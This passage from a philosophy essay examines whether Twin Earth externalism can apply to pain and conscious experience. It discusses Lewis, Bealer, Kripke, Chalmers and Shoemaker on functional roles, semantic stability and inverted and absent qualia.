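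Lewis thinks that both characters could really be in pain. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that the possibility of the madman counts against functionalism, because his state lacks the role, and the possibility of the Martian counts against the identity theory, because his state has the wrong physical nature. Lewis's solution is that pain is whatever state occupies the role in the appropriate population. For the Martian, that population is Martians. For the madman, it is human beings, and his state does play the role in most of them.

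Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, therefore uses "pain" as a name for the state that occupies the role, which may be one state in humans and another in Martians. "Being in pain" names what the two species share, which is being in whatever state occupies the role for one's own kind. Many functionalists instead apply "pain" to the shared property and call the occupant its realiser. Lewis objects that the shared property doesn't cause anything. Crediting it with effects would be like saying that meat cooked because it was either fried in one suburb or boiled in another, when someone fried it.

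Now suppose Nora's twin is a Martian with the same functional organisation as hers. If "pain" names the shared property, both are in pain in the same sense, and step 5 holds. If it names the occupant, Nora's word refers to a state of her nerves and the Martian's refers to a state of his feet, which looks much like the case of H2O and XYZ. A causal theory of content seems to favour this second reading, since if only the occupant causes anything, only the occupant can cause Nora to apply her concept. In *Self-Consciousness*, Bealer (1997) makes a related objection to functionalists who think that only realisers cause anything. He argues that they cannot use a causal theory to explain how a concept of belief comes to be about belief, because on their view the belief relation itself never causes anyone to apply the concept.

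So swapping the realiser may change what the word refers to. But a Twin Earth argument also needs a change of content, and the example of Alfred's apples showed that reference can change without one. If "pain" means "the state that occupies the pain role", Nora and the Martian can mean the same thing by it and refer to different states, just as people in two towns can mean the same thing by "the mayor". Their contents would differ only if "pain" picked out a state by its underlying nature, whatever that turned out to be, as "water" picks out a liquid.

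Lewis argues that "pain" doesn't work like "water". He compares a time when you were in severe pain with a situation as similar as possible in which some other state occupied the role of pain. Lewis thinks that you could not have told the two situations apart without laborious investigation. But if "pain" had to apply to the actual occupant in every possible situation, you would not have been in pain in the imagined one, and you would easily have noticed the difference. This argument doesn't work for water, because someone surrounded by XYZ has no water and can't tell. Lewis admits that an opponent could resist, for instance by holding that the actual occupant is not physical and that we would notice its absence. Even so, it is hard to accept that a person could be free of severe pain and have no way of noticing, as treating "pain" like "water" would seem to require.

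(Lewis is not fully committed to Putnam's verdict on water either. He thinks that we associate "water" with a cluster of conditions, some of which XYZ meets, so that speakers may reasonably go either way.)

The madman cannot be Nora's twin, because his state plays a different role from hers, but he is still a counterexample to step 4 as it stands. If he is in pain, the role a state plays in a particular thinker does not settle whether it is pain. Lewis limits such cases, because he thinks states that depart too far from the usual pattern do not count as pain. But he accepts that a person may be an exceptional member of her kind, and that what is typical of her kind does not depend on her alone.

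This makes a Twin Earth case possible. Imagine a species in which the firing of C-fibres normally follows insect bites and leads to scratching, while some other state has the functional role of pain. One member has unusual nerves, and his C-fibre firing has exactly the causes and effects that it has in Nora. The considerations that Lewis uses to choose a population conflict here, because this creature belongs to that species but would be normal in ours. If his own species counts for more, he has an itch and Nora has a pain, although their states match in functional role and their brains perhaps match in every detail. The first-order state would then vary with the surroundings.

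The contents of their judgements still might not vary. When this creature says "I am in pain", he may mean what the rest of his species means and be wrong. And since Lewis identifies being pain with feeling painful, we would have to say that a creature who screams, pulls his hand away and begs for relief feels only an itch, because of facts about the rest of his species. This seems a better reason to doubt the rule about populations than to accept the swap. Alward challenges the same rule with the case of a mad Martian, which combines Lewis's two characters.

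### Treating the rest of the mind as surroundings

A defender of the swap could reply that step 2 makes the twins share too much. Oscar and his twin need not share their lakes. Perhaps two people with matching thoughts about pain need not share the whole role of pain either, because the rest of the mind counts as the surroundings of those thoughts. Chalmers allows for different boundaries, as Otto's notebook illustrated, and a boundary could also lie inside the skin.

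Suppose Nora has a mechanism that receives signals from her sensations and produces judgements about them. We draw the boundary around this mechanism and hold fixed only its local role, meaning the signals it receives and what it does with them. In another person, an itch sends exactly the signal that pain sends in Nora. The two mechanisms are alike inside, but one receives its signal from a pain and the other from an itch, so on a causal theory their judgements are about different things. This case has the same structure as Putnam's, and it avoids step 3 because the itch can keep its own causes and most of its own effects.

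Such a case is harder to set up than it looks. When Nora judges that she is in pain, she expects to find an injury and may look for a painkiller. If those consequences belong to the local role, the other person will look for a burn, find a mosquito bite and have to explain the surprise. The two mechanisms will soon receive different information. We could prevent this by leaving such consequences out of the local role, but the more we leave out, the less reason we have to call the output a judgement that uses the concept of pain. The output might be only a label that the rest of the mind interprets.

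The triggers are also less local than a simple signal would be. Bealer notes that believing something cannot automatically cause a person to believe that she believes it, because each belief would then produce an infinite series of others. A more plausible rule is that someone who is thinking something will come to believe that she is if she considers the question. Considering a question is itself a mental state, connected to many others. If applying the concept of pain also depends on such states, the boundary has to expand to include them.

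Even if someone found a suitable boundary, the result would be weaker than Putnam's. The difference between Oscar's thoughts and his twin's is surprising because the two are alike in everything inside them, whereas Nora and the person with the itch are alike in only one small part. An internalist who thinks that everything inside a person together settles what she thinks can accept that the contents of one part depend on another. The local version may help explain how introspective mechanisms get their contents, but it does not show that the content of Nora's thought depends on anything outside her.

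### Roles that reach into the world

The argument also relies on "functional role" meaning the same thing in steps 1 and 4. Twins usually share only the part of their functional roles that lies inside the skin. If the role that makes a state pain extends beyond the skin, two people could share the inner part of that role and differ in the rest.

Describing a role so that it stops at the skin takes some care. Lewis discusses a footballer who kicks the ball to a team-mate. Describing her behaviour that way assumes a good deal about what she wants and believes, and about the ball, the field and the other players. Describing the angle of her knee and the speed of her foot avoids these assumptions, but would not fit a creature with a different body. Lewis suggests saying that she moved in such a way that, if there had been a ball in front of her and a team-mate some distance away, the ball would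 have come within the team-mate's reach. This description would be true of her even if there were no ball.

Functionalism does not require the role to stop there. Bealer mentions that functionalists can base their definitions on facts about the subject's environment, her community or even her ancestors' evolutionary history. Båve, in *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*, also allows that the roles that distinguish concepts may include causal relations to external things. Suppose that a state counts as pain only if damage to the body normally causes it. On Twin Earth, the things that look and feel like burns and cuts do not harm the body. Nora's twin has a state with the same inner causes and effects as her pain, but damage does not normally cause it. By this standard he is not in pain, and step 5 fails.

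This version of the swap is consistent, but it gives an implausible account of pain. The twin winces, wants the feeling to stop and says that it hurts. Most of us would conclude that he is in pain and that pain has different causes where he lives. A role that extends into the world is far more plausible for beliefs, because what a belief is about helps make it the belief it is. The argument against the swap is therefore stronger when the first-order state is a pain than when it is a belief about water.

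### Bealer's argument from self-consciousness

Steps 2 and 4 together require functionalists to define pain partly by the thoughts that people have about it. Bealer argues that this gives those thoughts the wrong contents. The argument uses Lewis's method of replacing every mental word in a psychological theory with a variable. Båve gives a version for pain, which starts from the principle that a person who is in pain, and who meets certain further conditions such as considering the matter, will believe that she is in pain. It then goes as follows:

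1. Replace "is in pain" with the variable R1 and "believes" with R2. The principle becomes: if someone has R1 and meets the further conditions, she stands in R2 to the proposition that she has R1.
2. By the functional definitions, a person is in pain if and only if some physical properties and relations fit the whole theory and she has the one in the place of R1. She believes something if and only if she stands to it in the relation that takes the place of R2.
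3. Suppose that Nora is in pain and meets the conditions, and that C-fibre firing takes the place of R1. Then she stands in R2 to the proposition that her C-fibres are firing.
4. So, by the definition of belief, Nora believes that her C-fibres are firing.

But nobody learns about nerve fibres just by burning a hand. Bealer's original version uses self-conscious awareness instead of belief, and assumes that people can be aware in this way only of their mental properties. If Nora is aware in this way of having a certain realiser, then that realiser must be the property of being in pain, and most functionalists deny that it is.

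A functionalist could avoid Bealer's argument by leaving the word "pain" in place inside the report of Nora's belief, but the definition of pain would then contain the word "pain" and be circular. A functionalist could also drop the principle connecting pain with beliefs about pain. Michael Tooley has questioned whether functionalists should include such principles, and Bealer has replied that his own argument is a proof, whose validity Tooley seems to accept. Båve reports that leading functionalists who have addressed the matter think their definitions need these principles. Dropping them would also remove much of the support for step 2, so a functionalist who did so could no longer use the argument against the swap.

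Under the faulty definitions, Nora would believe that her C-fibres were firing, and her Martian twin would believe that the cavities in his feet were inflating. Two people with the same functional role would have thoughts with different contents simply because their pains had different realisers, which is the result a Twin Earth argument about pain is meant to establish.

Bealer gives a good reason to reject it. Nora and the Martian can each infer from "I am in pain" that someone is in pain, and they agree on that conclusion. They could not agree if her conclusion concerned nerve fibres and his concerned cavities. By contrast, Oscar and his twin only seem to agree when each says "there is water nearby". An externalist could reply that the agreement about pain is also only apparent. But learning that the liquids were different made us doubt that Oscar and his twin agreed, whereas learning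 about the Martian's feet gives us little reason to think that he means something else by "pain".

Båve accepts that Bealer's argument refutes the standard version of functionalism but not that it refutes every version. Bealer assumes that the content of the word "pain" is the property of being in pain. Some philosophers hold instead that its content is a concept, and that a concept's psychological role makes it the concept it is. On this view, the principle should be that someone in pain comes to believe a proposition containing the concept of pain. The concept then gets its own variable, separate from the one for pain itself, so Nora no longer ends up with beliefs about her nerves. Båve holds that the concept refers to whatever best fits the beliefs in which people use it, allowing for how natural the candidates are.

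Bealer thinks the problem returns even if we begin with self-attribution instead of belief, because people attribute to themselves the property of being in pain and not merely a concept of it. *Fregean equivocation and ramsification on sparse theories* (2000) also rejects the charge, made by Mark McCullagh among others, that his argument confuses two uses of mental words. Båve's reply still seems sufficient, since Bealer claims to refute all the familiar versions of functionalism, and one coherent version that survived would defeat that claim. But Båve admits that the proposal fails if we cannot identify the concept of pain without mentioning that it refers to pain. On this proposal, twins whose concepts have the same role would automatically share the concept, so swapping in a new first-order state could at most change what the concept refers to.

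Bealer has a separate argument that bears directly on step 4. He defines an artificial relation called thunking. What someone thunks is what she thinks, with thinking and thunking exchanged wherever they occur in it. Someone who thinks that 1 + 1 = 2 also thunks that 1 + 1 = 2, because neither relation occurs in that thought. Someone who thinks that she thinks something thunks that she thunks something. Bealer argues that any true claim in a psychological theory about the role of thinking is equally true of thunking, although they are different relations. If so, functional role alone does not settle which relation thinking is.

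This is a problem for functional definitions, but it does not provide a pair of twins. Anyone who thinks something also thunks something, so we cannot give Nora one relation and her twin the other. Functionalists could exclude thunking by requiring mental properties to be natural ones rather than artificial constructions. Bealer welcomes that requirement, because he thinks mental properties are natural and basic, and that no pattern of realisers defines them. If he is right, step 4 is false, and something might have the role of pain without being pain. It would not follow that a twin could use "pain" to refer to it, as Oscar's twin uses "water" to refer to XYZ. *Mental Properties* tests that possibility with a separate Twin Earth case.

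## The test applied to the words 'pain' and 'conscious'

Bealer's *Mental Properties* (1994) adapts Putnam's story by varying nerve fibres instead of liquids. He argues against identity theorists, who equate pain with the firing of C-fibres and so have to deny that a creature without C-fibres could be in pain. That denial seems wrong, but identity theorists can reply that it also seems as if water could have turned out to contain no hydrogen. If Putnam and Kripke are right, that possibility is an illusion, because water is H2O and nothing without hydrogen could be water. The apparent possibility of pain without C-fibres may be an illusion of the same sort.

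Bealer uses "scientific essentialism" for the view that some truths could not have been otherwise, even though we can learn them only from empirical science. He accepts the view for water. Whether it extends to pain depends, he thinks, on whether the argument for it in the case of water also works for pain.

### The same behaviour with different fibres

The case goes like this:

1. Suppose that on Earth all and only the creatures in pain have firing C-fibres.
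2. We visit a Twin Earth whose inhabitants look like us and respond to everything as we do. They say things that, in English, would describe how dreadful pain is. Their dentists inject something they call "anesthetic", and their torturers obtain confessions.
3. We discover that this behaviour goes with the firing of a different kind of fibre. It consists largely of unfamiliar ingredients, where ours consists largely of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon.
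4. We ask whether these creatures are in pain.

Bealer thinks we would have very good evidence that they are in pain, though we could not be certain, because behaviour never guarantees a feeling. But what matters most for his argument is that attributing pain to these creatures doesn't strike us as wrong. The argument about water starts from our intuition that XYZ is not water, and the identity theorist has no similar intuition about pain to start from.

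Bealer argues that our reaction to the water case does not depend on believing that water is H2O. Suppose that chemists had been wrong all along and the water on Earth was really some compound ABC. We would still judge that the XYZ on Twin Earth was not water, although we don't believe that water is ABC. So the lack of a similar reaction in the case of pain can't be explained just by the fact that we don't seriously believe that pain always goes with C-fibres.

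A missing reaction removes the main reason for thinking that "pain" picks out a hidden physical nature as "water" does, but it does not prove that fibres are irrelevant to pain. It also does not favour Bealer's own view over functionalism, because functionalists would expect the same result, just as they expect Lewis's Martian to be in pain. Bealer grants that his argument is consistent with some versions of functionalism.

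### Why nothing merely seems like pain

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) contrasts heat with pain in a way that would explain why the reaction is missing. We recognise heat by a sensation it produces in us. Heat is the motion of molecules, but there could have been creatures who got that sensation from something else and felt nothing in the presence of fast-moving molecules. As far as they could tell, they would be in our position. They might even use the word "heat" for whatever caused their sensation, but it would not be heat. Kripke thinks that people who say heat could have turned out not to be molecular motion are misdescribing a possibility of this kind.

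He sees no way to give the same explanation for pain. Anyone in the position she would be in if she had a pain has one, and anyone in the position she would be in without a pain has none. We pick out heat by an accidental property, its effect on us, but we pick out pain by how it feels, and nothing could feel that way without being pain.

Kripke also asks what God would have to do to create heat and pain. To create heat, He needs only to set molecules moving. Making creatures who feel that motion as heat is a further task, but heat exists without them. To create pain, He would apparently have to make C-fibres fire and then also make creatures feel the firing as pain, rather than as a tickle, warmth or nothing. If that really is a further task, then C-fibres could fire without pain, and the two are not identical. Kripke presents this as a reason why the usual comparison with heat or water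 does not help identity theorists, but he does not claim to prove that they have no other defence.

Putnam's case needs a liquid that seems like water to people but isn't water, so a matching case for pain would need a state that seems like pain to its owner but isn't pain. If Kripke is right, no such state is possible. We can wonder what the creatures with the strange fibres feel, but once we suppose that they feel what we feel when we are in pain, they are in pain too, whatever their fibres are like.

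In *Brains and Behaviour*, written before his work on Twin Earth, Putnam compared "pain" with the names of diseases, but he put a limit on the comparison. After the discovery of the polio virus, doctors concluded that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had never had polio. Similarly, "pain" might mean the condition that normally makes people wince and say "ouch", so it seems that somebody could have all the symptoms of pain without being in pain. But while a man can have severe polio without knowing it, and can hallucinate a pink elephant, Putnam held that he can't hallucinate a pain, because any situation he can't distinguish from being in pain counts as one in which he is in pain.

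Putnam was quite willing to change the rest of the story. He imagined a species that feels pain only in a magnetic field, which does its members no detectable harm, and whose members never show their pain except by calmly reporting it. He thought that these beings would clearly have pains in our sense. (Many functionalists would disagree, since the pains have lost most of their usual causes and effects.)

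In *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, Soames rejects Kripke's account of heat, on which we first notice a sensation and then use "heat" for its unknown cause. Soames holds that the sensation is our perception of heat, just as seeing his dog Lilly is a perception of Lilly. If someone asks what he means by "heat", he can move closer to the stove. Pain differs because it is itself a perception, usually of an injury, rather than something we perceive through a sensation. Soames also explains more simply why it seems that heat might not have been molecular motion. We need evidence to discover that it is, so we can conceive that it isn't, and we mistake what is conceivable for what is possible. An identity theorist can explain the apparent possibility of pain without C-fibres in the same way.

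This is a good objection to Kripke's argument against the identity theory, but it doesn't give us a state that feels like pain and isn't pain. Soames agrees that there is no pain without an experience of pain, and explains this by saying that pains are experiences. So the part of Kripke's contrast between heat and pain that causes problems for a Twin Earth case remains. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* tries to remove the contrast by treating the sensation of heat as the essential property of heat. But then there would be no heat in a fire that nobody was near, and that is not what Kripke, or a physicist, means by "heat".

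### Two ways of rewording an intuition

The argument about water has to deal with two conflicting intuitions, that XYZ would not be water and that water could have turned out to contain no hydrogen. Essentialists could declare the second mistaken, but their opponents could just as easily declare the first mistaken. Essentialists do better if they can show that both intuitions are correct and that people have worded the second badly. According to Bealer, Kripke offers two ways to reword it.

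The first method turns the claim about water into a claim about speakers. There could have been a population in an epistemic situation qualitatively identical to ours, with the same sort of experiences and evidence, who would have spoken truly in saying "some water contains no hydrogen". The people of Twin Earth in 1750 might have been such a population. The reworded claim is true and consistent with the view that water has to be H2O.

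The second method is to replace words with descriptions that pick out the same things. "Water might not have been H2O" becomes something like "the clear, thirst-quenching stuff might not have been this chemical compound", which is also true and compatible with essentialism.

Bealer accepts only the first method. One complaint about the second is that Kripke, who famously argued that names do not stand for descriptions, is badly placed to say that speakers have descriptions in mind whenever they report an intuition that conflicts with his view. A more serious complaint is that both sides can use the method, so it gives neither an advantage. An opponent of essentialism can say that "water" simply means the clear, thirst-quenching stuff, take "water might not have been H2O" literally, and reword the Twin Earth intuition instead. On this account, people have noticed only that the clear, thirst-quenching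 stuff here differs from the clear, thirst-quenching stuff on Twin Earth.

Only the essentialist can use the first method. Bealer's opponent is an internalist, who thinks that people in qualitatively identical epistemic situations must mean the same by their words. Suppose this internalist rewords the Twin Earth intuition as the claim that people in our epistemic situation could truly say "XYZ is not water". By his own theory, those people mean what we mean, so they are right only if XYZ is not water, the conclusion he wanted to avoid. The essentialist thinks that such people could mean something else by "water", so he can reword the intuition about hydrogen without this difficulty.

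Bealer also complains that Kripke neglected the first method when he turned to pain. This seems unfair, because Kripke says explicitly that he is considering people in the same epistemic situation, and Pereira (2023), in *Bealer to Kripke, On Mental Properties*, includes those remarks in an account of the first method. Bealer has a better point when he says, following Richard Boyd, that Kripke examined the word "pain" but forgot about "C-fibres".

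### Semantic stability

Bealer introduces the idea of semantic stability to deal with both words. An expression is semantically stable if any population in an epistemic situation qualitatively identical to ours would have to mean by it what we mean. "Water" is not stable, because the people of Twin Earth could be in such a situation and mean something else. Bealer thinks "pain" is stable. If anyone doubts this, he suggests replacing the word with "this", said while attending to the felt quality of a sharp pain. People in exactly the same situation would be attending to the same quality, so their "this" would pick out the same thing as ours.

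"C-fibres" is not stable. Bealer describes a world where conscious speakers live among automata that only appear to have feelings. Scientists there often observe a silicon-based process in the automata's heads and call it "firing C-fibres", but the process never occurs in the speakers. If these speakers said "something is in pain but lacks firing C-fibres", they would be right. So the identity theorist can, after all, use the first method to explain away the intuition that pain without C-fibres is possible, relying only on the instability of "C-fibres".

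Bealer therefore restates the intuition without mentioning C-fibres. If essentialism is true of water, it is presumably true of C-fibres too, and biologists can discover what something must be like to be one. Suppose that it must have at least 74,985,263 functionally related parts that are not themselves conscious. (Bealer makes up the number, which stands for a count that might go down to large molecules.) The argument is then:

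1. There could be a being that is in pain but has no parts containing 74,985,263 or more functionally related nonconscious parts.
2. If being in pain is the same property as having firing C-fibres, then nothing could be in pain without having firing C-fibres.
3. Nothing could have firing C-fibres without having parts of that kind.
4. So being in pain is not the same property as having firing C-fibres.

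Number words are stable, and Bealer thinks that "part", "function" and "conscious" are too. If we reword the first premise as a claim about what other speakers could truly say, the claim stays the same, because they would mean the same thing by its words as we do.

An identity theorist can still deny the first premise, but not by comparing it with the illusion about water. Pereira thinks another possible explanation is that we may have two concepts of a single property and mistake the difference between the concepts for a difference between properties. This reply does not require "pain" to behave like "water", so the missing reaction on Twin Earth does not count against it. Its defenders would still have to explain why the first premise seems true even though it does not mention C-fibres.

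Even if "pain" is semantically stable, it may not keep its meaning between twins who share only a functional role. Stability concerns populations in the same epistemic situation, and that situation includes what they feel. An identity theorist can agree that everyone in our situation means pain by "pain", and add that nobody could be in our situation without C-fibres. If a twin had a state with the functional role of pain but a different feel, or no feel at all, he would not be in our epistemic situation, so the definition of stability would not settle what his word meant.

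### "Conscious" and other resistant words

We can run the same test on "conscious". Suppose that every conscious being on Earth has a certain microstructure in its brain, and that the people of Twin Earth, who talk about their experiences just as we do, have a different one. We might wonder whether they are conscious, but calling them conscious does not sound wrong in the way that calling XYZ "water" does.

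In *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, Chalmers lists "conscious" among the words to which Putnam's sort of case does not seem to extend, at least in their core uses. The list also includes "bachelor", "friend", "action", "cause", "part", "fundamental", "two" and "and", but not "pain". He says that the familiar arguments, which work for names, for words like "water" and for deferential uses, do not on the face of it apply to the listed words, though he does not claim to prove that these words resist every possible case. He also notes that semantic stability is closely related to a version of his own notion of Twin-Earthability that compares the meanings of the twins' words instead of their referents.

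One could argue from the causal theory of reference that every word is Twin-Earthable, since on that theory changing what causes people to use a word should change what it refers to. Chalmers answers that there is little reason to apply the theory to every word. The best evidence for it comes from the words that already support Twin Earth cases, and he thinks a causal account is hopeless for several of the words on his list.

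He does not say which ones. "And" and "two" are plausible candidates, because it is hard to imagine what we could remove from the environment to change their reference. "Conscious" is less clear. If introspection works by detecting mental states, being conscious may well help cause people to call themselves conscious, and a causal theory could begin from that. But a Twin Earth case would also need a twin whose use of the word has some other cause. Chalmers's twins share their conscious experiences, so the twin would be conscious too. The two cases would have to differ in some other way that affected what the word refers to, and it is not obvious what that difference could be.

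Some sentences combine a resistant word with one whose reference varies between twins. Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, describes twins who both think "There are thoughts on Earth". The twins differ because each uses "Earth" for his own planet. Nothing in the example suggests that "thoughts" applies to different sorts of things on the two planets. A name's reference can vary without any deference, so this may be a genuine case of such variation, but the word that varies is not a mental one.

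Jacquette's own aim is to show that Putnam's set-up is incoherent. The twins are supposed to have the same thoughts because their brains match, but if they are thinking of different planets, their thoughts cannot be the same. Jacquette also argues that we cannot say which planet is really Earth, since people on both use the name for their own. Neither objection seems strong. Externalists agree that the twins' thoughts differ in content, and they need the twins to match only in some narrower respect. We can also use "Earth" for our own planet even if people on the other planet use it for theirs, just as two people in a room can both say "I" without confusion.

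### Pain as a natural kind

An identity theorist could explain the missing reaction by comparing pain with jade. The word "jade" applies to chemically different compounds. If these have no natural property in common, perhaps human pain and fish pain have none either. Bealer, who credits the comparison to Jaegwon Kim, considers it as a reply to the argument that pain must be a single natural property because such different species have it.

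On Twin Earth, the suggestion would be that the strange fibres are another variety of pain, which would explain why we are willing to say that the creatures are in pain. This is a proposal about the non-deferential use of "pain", so Chalmers's restriction does not exclude it. But it does not help anyone who wants the twins' words to refer to different things. If "pain" covers both kinds of fibre, it covers both on each planet, much as "water" would have covered H2O and XYZ if the rivers of Earth had contained a mixture. If it covers only the varieties that exist on Earth, we should find it counterintuitive to say that the creatures are in pain, but we don't.

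Bealer answers the comparison with jade by saying that creatures with very different bodies could share a feeling. The identity theorist may accept this and say that being in pain is the property of having firing C-fibres, or firing silicon fibres, or any other physical state sufficient for pain. The argument about the 74,985,263 parts does not refute this theory. To refute it, Bealer needs the stronger premise that something could be in pain without having any multiplicity of functionally related nonmental parts. He admits that many people hesitate to accept this premise.

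Bealer supports the stronger premise with a further argument. Suppose it is false, so that nothing could be in pain without having a great many nonmental parts. This claim contains only stable terms, so Bealer thinks that a sufficiently intelligent being could discover its truth by reason alone. If that being then felt a pain, it could deduce that it had such parts. But nobody could prove in this way that they had a body, so the stronger premise must be true.

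The weakest step seems to be the claim that reason alone could settle the matter. Bealer relies on the similarity between this question and the one about the 74,985,263 parts, which he thinks we can already answer. Identity theorists who were unsure about the parts question will not find the comparison very persuasive, and they may think that pure reason cannot establish some connections between pain and the body, even when we state them in stable terms.

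### Borrowed concepts of experience

Derek Ball and Michael Tye raise a different challenge. They argue that people can use concepts of experience deferentially, as Burge's patient used the concept of arthritis. If they are right, a person can have the concept of an experience without having had the experience. Their main example is Frank Jackson's character Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about seeing red but has spent her life in a black-and-white environment. On their view, she can still think about the experience of red by relying on people outside who have had it.

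This makes it easy to construct a Twin Earth case about experience, with two Marys who are internally alike, each in her own black-and-white room. People in the first Mary's community use "the experience of red" for the experience that ripe tomatoes give us, while people in the second Mary's community use it for the experience that grass gives us. When the two Marys wonder what the experience of red is like, they are wondering about different mental states, even though they are internally alike.

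But the state that varies belongs to other people, and the Marys think about different experiences only because they borrow their words from different communities, so the expression doesn't count as Twin-Earthable. The case also has little to do with self-knowledge. When Mary leaves her room, sees a tomato and thinks "so *this* is what it is like", she no longer seems to need anyone else to settle which experience she means.

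Ball and Tye's position would threaten Bealer's and Chalmers's conclusions only if people had no other way of thinking about their experiences. Some people hold that every use of every word is deferential, and Chalmers offers them another definition, on which we compare twins whose communities are also twins, so that no difference can come from the way other people talk. The two Marys would fail this test, because the people around them use "the experience of red" differently. "Water" would pass, because nobody on Earth or Twin Earth in 1750 knew anything about the liquids that would have led them to use the word differently.

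### Whether to trust the reactions

Bealer's case depends on comparing two reactions, one to XYZ and one to the strange fibres. Slezak (2011), in *Philosophers, three year olds & autistics*, argues that we should not trust the first. In a well-known psychological experiment, three-year-olds who are asked what another person believes about a situation tend to answer with what is actually true, even when that person has no way of knowing it. Slezak thinks that philosophers make the same mistake about Twin Earth when they read their own knowledge that the liquid is XYZ into the mind of a man who has never heard of XYZ.

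Slezak also mentions Gabriel Segal's evidence that intuitions about such cases vary among the Maya, but he considers this a secondary problem. He thinks that even if everyone on Earth agreed about XYZ, their agreement would not establish a theory of content.

Slezak's diagnosis would affect non-deferential uses as much as deferential ones, but it would not rescue the view that pain is a natural kind. That view is modelled on water, and if we were wrong about water, there would be little reason to extend the mistake to pain. The pain case also suggests that the diagnosis is incomplete. We know something about the creatures' fibres that they may not know, just as we know something about XYZ that Oscar's twin does not, yet we are not inclined to deny that the creatures are in pain. Knowing a hidden fact is therefore not enough to produce the reaction we have in the water case, and the kind of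 word must matter too.

*The Origins of Modal Error* (Bealer 2004) gives a more general defence of relying on intuitions. Bealer accepts that they can be wrong, since the basic principles of naive set theory seem true to almost everyone but lead to contradictions. But we still trust our senses although they sometimes mislead us, and he thinks we should treat intuitions the same way unless we have a special reason to doubt them. He argues that rejecting them without such a reason is self-defeating. He also thinks that intuitions about particular cases are usually more reliable than intuitions about general principles, which favours the verdict on the strange fibres over any theory of what pain must be.

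Slezak would say that he has given a special reason, but his reason applies to judgements about what other people think, whereas Bealer asked whether certain creatures are in pain. The more serious worry about Bealer's verdict is that he described only the creatures' fibres and behaviour. Readers who say the creatures are in pain have probably assumed that the creatures feel what we feel, and these readers may answer differently if they learn that the same behaviour goes with another feeling.

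## Conscious qualities that might differ while functional role stays the same

The creatures with the strange fibres behave just as we do when we are in pain, but perhaps they feel something else. If so, their word "pain" might stand for a different feeling from ours. This is hard to imagine clearly, because we can barely describe the effects of pain without mentioning how bad it feels. Colour is an easier example. Suppose that red things have always given Nora's twin the sort of experience that green things give Nora, and vice versa. He learned the word "red" from tomatoes, as she did, and he stops at the same traffic lights. His experiences of red and green things have the same functional roles as hers, but they differ in phenomenal character, or what it is like to have them.

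Philosophers call the felt qualities of experiences qualia. In an inverted spectrum, two people's colour qualia are swapped while the functional roles stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* quotes John Locke's 1689 version, in which a violet gives one man the experience that a marigold gives another. Both men call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so neither could ever discover the difference. This is probably the best candidate for a Twin Earth case inside the mind, because a colour quality seems able to change roles and stay the same quality, whereas an itch that took over the role of pain would arguably stop being an itch.

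### Would the swap show?

The twins have to match in everything they do and are disposed to do, and human colour vision makes this difficult. The most saturated yellows are lighter than the most saturated blues. If Nora's twin saw every hue as its opposite, he would judge the most saturated colours he calls "blue" to be lighter than the most saturated ones he calls "yellow", and Nora would disagree. People can also distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so he would fail to tell apart some bluish reds that look different to her.

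In *Functionalism and Qualia*, Shoemaker (1975) replies that our colour experience could have been more symmetrical than it is. We know from old photographs and films what it is like to see only black, white and grey, and those shades can be reversed without disturbing the relations between them. Others imagine a species with a perfectly symmetrical range of colours. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reject both suggestions, arguing that no possible range of qualities is symmetrical. Smaller differences between people do seem to be real. In one experiment with 50 people, the wavelength that looked purely green, with no blue or yellow in it, varied from 490 to 520 nanometres. But the experiment detected those differences, so these people are not functional twins.

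Another argument starts with an inversion within one person. Somebody could wake up to find that the sky looked the way glowing coals used to look. She could then learn to call the sky "blue" again, and later forget that it had ever looked different. By that point she would behave like everyone else. If this can happen to an adult, it seems that someone could see colors inverted from birth. Daniel Dennett and others doubt the middle steps, because once she has adapted completely and has no sense that anything is wrong, perhaps the sky looks to her as it did before the inversion.

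None of this proves that two people could match in functional role and differ in quality. We can conceive of such a pair, but as the example of heat and molecular motion showed, that doesn't make the pair possible. A functionalist about qualities has to deny that it is possible, and the case for swapped qualities is weaker than its familiarity suggests. We can still ask what would follow if such a swap could happen.

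### What "this quality" refers to

Nora looks at a tomato, attends to how it looks to her, and thinks that her experience has *this* quality. Her twin would express his belief in the same words, but he is attending to a different quality, so the two beliefs seem to be about different things. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (Chalmers 2003) calls beliefs about one's own experiences first-person phenomenal beliefs.

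Shoemaker agrees that people whose experiences differed in this way would plausibly have different beliefs about them. He distinguishes two uses of an expression such as "appeared-blue-to". In the first, it applies to anyone in whatever qualitative state blue things normally cause in that person. Functionalists can define this use, and both Nora and her twin can be appeared-blue-to in this sense. In the second, Shoemaker stipulates that the phrase names the particular quality he experienced when he saw blue things in April 1974. If his spectrum had later inverted, blue things would no longer have made him appeared-blue-to in this sense. Functionalists cannot define the second use, because another quality could have played the same role.

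The twins' thoughts plausibly differ in content too. Alfred's thoughts shared a content when one apple replaced another because the apples looked alike to him, so he could think of both in the same way. Nora and her twin have no common appearance through which to think of their different qualities, since the appearance is what differs.

However, this does not make the content wide. Nora and her twin have the same surroundings but different experiences. If experiences are physical, their brains differ too. If they are not, their brains could match, but a dualist would still count the difference as internal. *Functional* twins can therefore think different thoughts about their experiences without any difference in their environments. Chalmers treats phenomenal properties as intrinsic, meaning that they do not depend on anything outside the subject. On that assumption, an inverted pair is no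 evidence for externalism.

Functionalists who accept the swap could identify each quality with the neural state that plays the relevant role in human beings. *On Leaving Out What It’s Like* mentions this fallback, which would explain how two people with the same functional organisation could differ in quality. On this view "this quality" would name a realiser, and the case would resemble that of Nora and the Martian, except that Nora and her twin have different feelings, which neither can compare. Some philosophers conclude from this inability that it makes no sense to ask whether two people's qualities are the same. If they are right, there is no fact about whether the twins' thoughts concern different qualities, and the candidate fails for another reason.

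### Shoemaker on pain without feeling

If a state with the role of pain could have a different feel, perhaps it could have none. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor raised this possibility, known as absent qualia, as an objection to functionalism in 1972. Functionalists would have to say that someone in such a state was in pain although he felt nothing. Shoemaker allows inverted qualia but argues that absent qualia are impossible:

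1. Pain tends to make a person act in certain ways, believe that something is wrong with his body, and believe that he has a pain that feels a certain way.
2. If a state without feeling could fill the whole role of pain, it would have all of these effects, including the last.
3. So the presence or absence of feeling would make no difference to what the state caused.
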